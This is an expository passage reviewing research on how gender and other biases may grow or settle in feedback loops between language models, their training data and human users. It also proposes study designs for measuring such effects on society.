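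A model's bias might also settle at a level particular to that model. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, tested repeated prompting without retraining. They started with 50 instructions, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse", and had Gemma 2 2B write five new ones from each, for three generations. One measure classed an instruction as biased if its wording was much closer to the male sample instructions than to the female ones, or the reverse. Across three sets of instructions, the biased share rose from 8.0% to 10.9% in the set that began lowest, and fell from 18.0% to 13.4% and from 27.3% to 20.3% in the other two.

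Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model pulls text towards its own level of bias, around 11% to 13%. The third set was still far above that range when the experiment ended. A second measure, which counted stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs, rose from 20.0% to 34.2% in one set and from 46.7% to 57.9% in another, and stayed near 54% in the third. If bias does settle at some level, that level depends on the measure.

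### When people change as well

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, modelled both loops together. In their mathematics, a user sees several outputs and tends to pick the one that best matches the user's taste. The next model learns from the picks, and the user's taste then moves towards what that model produces:

new taste = (1 − β) × old taste + β × average of the new model's output

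The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly tastes change. If the developer trains only on the chosen outputs, a kind of output that starts far enough ahead becomes the only kind produced, and tastes shift to match. For example, the surgeon could end up being a man in every story, or a woman in every story, depending on which was ahead at the start. If the developer mixes in enough outside data, the result is the same from any starting point.

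It is unclear how much outside data is enough. Wei and colleagues prove a bound for a single round of training, but on its own it guarantees this result only if model outputs make up less than a sixth of the training data. A larger share may be safe in practice. They also treat the outside data as fixed. If people whose tastes have changed write that data, it changes too, as in the "drifts too" column of the worked example. The researchers checked their results with image generators and with a language model that wrote about news topics, but they did not test gender.

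Users can also affect the loop by leaving. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026) simulated a service whose left-leaning users gradually drop out. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on its own news articles under these conditions, the share of its articles with a right-wing slant rose from 56% to 71% in three rounds. When it trained on human-written articles with the same loss of users, the share rose only to 60%, so the departures alone explain little of the increase. Not every kind of bias grew, even in this study. In a separate test, the gap between the model's accuracy on easy and hard mathematics questions tended to shrink. The study did not test the equivalent for gender, which would be a writing assistant that serves women badly, loses them as users and then learns mostly from men.

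Experiments with people have tested part of the second loop. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked 50 people whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers classified 65% of the groups as sad. Another 50 people answered "sad" 50% of the time on their own. When they then saw the network's answer after each of their own, their average rose to 56%, and to 61% in the last block of trials. When people learned from other people's answers instead, the bias did not grow.

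The network exaggerated the bias in its training answers most when those answers were unreliable. Glickman and Sharot trained it on answers that were random except for a 3-point bias towards "sad", and it answered "sad" every time. When the answers were accurate apart from the same bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points. A language model might likewise exaggerate a gender bias most when the text has few clues about a person's gender, as in a story about an unnamed surgeon.

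In another experiment, 100 people chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager, before and after seeing pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men made up 85% of the generator's pictures. Participants chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. The share of choices that went to any male face rose from about 54% to 58%. In a group that saw abstract patterns instead, that share went from 49% to 48%. The study did not test gender separately from race, but it suggests that ordinary AI pictures can change people's judgements about who does a job.

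Glickman and Sharot describe a feedback loop, but they followed it for only one cycle. They didn't train another network on the second group's answers or test whether the changes lasted. Their results also suggest that the effect might fade. People working alone leaned towards "sad" at first, but less so with practice, choosing it 57% of the time in the first block and 52% in later ones. People who worked with an accurate algorithm also became more accurate.

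### Whether small effects add up

Even without a runaway loop, small effects might still matter because so many people use language models. Psychologists have argued over a similar claim about the Implicit Association Test. *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015) compares two reviews of how well the test predicts racial discrimination. One found an average correlation of 0.236 and the other found 0.148. They differed mostly because they had different rules about which results to include. The paper argues that even the smaller correlation could matter, because discrimination can affect many people at once or the same person repeatedly.

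A correlation of 0.148 can seem large or small depending on how it is expressed. If half of all employers scored high on the test and half treated black applicants worse than white ones, 57% of high scorers would discriminate, compared with 43% of low scorers. The test would also account for only 2% of the variation in employers' behaviour.

Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, whose earlier review had produced the lower figure, replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2015) that the test was a poor predictor in all the reviews. In their subtitle, they describe the effects' social significance as "unknown", which is the better description. The calculation about employers shows what a correlation could mean if it reflected cause and effect, which a correlation alone can't establish.

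*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher and colleagues, 2019) addressed cause and effect more directly by combining 492 studies. Various procedures changed people's scores on tests of automatic associations, usually a little and for a short time. The procedures generally had trivial effects on behaviour, and the changes in scores did not explain those effects. So if a chatbot's stories shifted readers' automatic associations, that would be weak evidence that the readers would hire differently.

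The claim that small effects add up also combines two ideas. Adding across people is simple arithmetic, provided that the effect is real. That is hard to know, since a slight flaw in a study could produce a false effect of the same size. Building up within one person requires something more, which is that the effect of one exposure lasts until the next. If a constant share fades in between, repeated exposure levels off at:

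total effect = effect of one exposure ÷ share that fades before the next

How much the effects build up depends as much on how quickly they fade as on how large they are at first. Suppose each week of stereotyped stories shifts a reader's belief by 0.01 standard deviations (an invented figure). If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades each week, the total never exceeds 0.10. If half fades, it never exceeds 0.02. If nothing fades, it reaches 0.52 within a year. There is very little evidence on the rate of fading. The search-engine experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues followed people for only three days.

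To build up, the effects also have to point in the same direction. They may not if a chatbot portrays both engineers and nurses as women, which could counter the stereotype about engineers but reinforce the one about nurses. Adding up only the harmful changes, or only the helpful ones, would give the wrong total.

### Why effects on society are hard to trace

If the number of women training as surgeons fell over the next ten years, a researcher who wanted to find out whether language models contributed would first need to know who had read which machine-written text. But people read such text in articles, advertisements and colleagues' emails without knowing where it came from. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated images circulate online, many of which reach people who have never used an image generator.

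Companies hold the best records of what people ask language models and what answers they get, but keep them private. Wang, Cai and their co-authors say they simulated users because they couldn't access real data on preferences. OpenAI's 2024 study of names drew on millions of real conversations, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same records.

The models also change faster than careers do. GPT-5.1 made far more of its story animals male than GPT-4o had. A girl who used a chatbot at ten and applied to medical school at eighteen might have used a dozen models with different gender biases. A survey question about how often she used "AI" would not distinguish between them.

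Parents, school, television and surgeons' working hours could all affect whether a girl chooses to become a surgeon. Researchers would normally account for these other causes by comparing chatbot users with similar non-users. But non-users may differ in age, income and attitudes, and they still read what users write. If chatbots change what both groups read, the groups can look the same even though both have changed.

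Nobody can identify the women who would have become surgeons if stereotypes hadn't put them off. Someone who is turned down for a job because of a biased screening tool can complain, and an investigator can rerun the tool. But a girl who never considers surgery has no rejection to appeal and may not know that anything influenced her.

### Studies that could find out

A company could learn a good deal from the way it releases a new model. Suppose it changes how often its chatbot makes surgeons women, and releases the change in some regions, chosen at random, six months before the others. Researchers could then compare what people in both groups of regions write without the chatbot's help:

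effect = change in early regions − change in late regions

If the share of women among surgeons in people's own stories rose from 30% to 34% in the early regions and from 31% to 33% in the late ones, the estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, or 2 percentage points. Subtracting one increase from the other removes the influence of anything that affected all the regions equally, such as a popular television series about a woman surgeon. The estimate would be too low if people in the late regions read a lot of text from the early ones. The comparison also works only until the second release, so it suits changes in writing and belief better than slower changes in careers.

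To measure what people receive from a language model, an independent auditor could run an agreed program on the logs inside a company's systems and publish only totals. The program could select requests that leave a character's gender open, count the women and men in the replies, and record how often users changed the gender or asked again. Repeating the count for every new model would give researchers a record of exposure over time to compare with other data. The audit would miss edits people make after copying text into other software, and the auditor would have to protect users' privacy.

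Only a long-running panel could track what the same people read, believe and choose over time. Each year, participants could share their chat histories, answer questions about women and men in various jobs, write a short story without assistance and report the courses or jobs they had applied for. Comparing their answers from year to year would help show whether their beliefs changed before or after their chatbot use did. Participants would still choose how much to use chatbots, so the panel would be stronger if it gave a random group free access to a particular model or a more balanced version of it.

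Such a panel would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group. If people's first answers correlate at 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for the first answers reduces this to about 3,200. Researchers would need to recruit more people at the start because some leave a panel every year. Those who leave may also be the ones who changed most.

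None of these designs would show whether a model's text had influenced later models. To test that, a developer could train two versions of a new model, one on its usual data and one on the same data with earlier models' text removed, and compare the characters they create. The developer would need a way to recognise that text. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began watermarking the company's machine translations so that they could avoid training on them. Text without a watermark is harder to identify, and a watermark can't identify what people write themselves under a model's influence.
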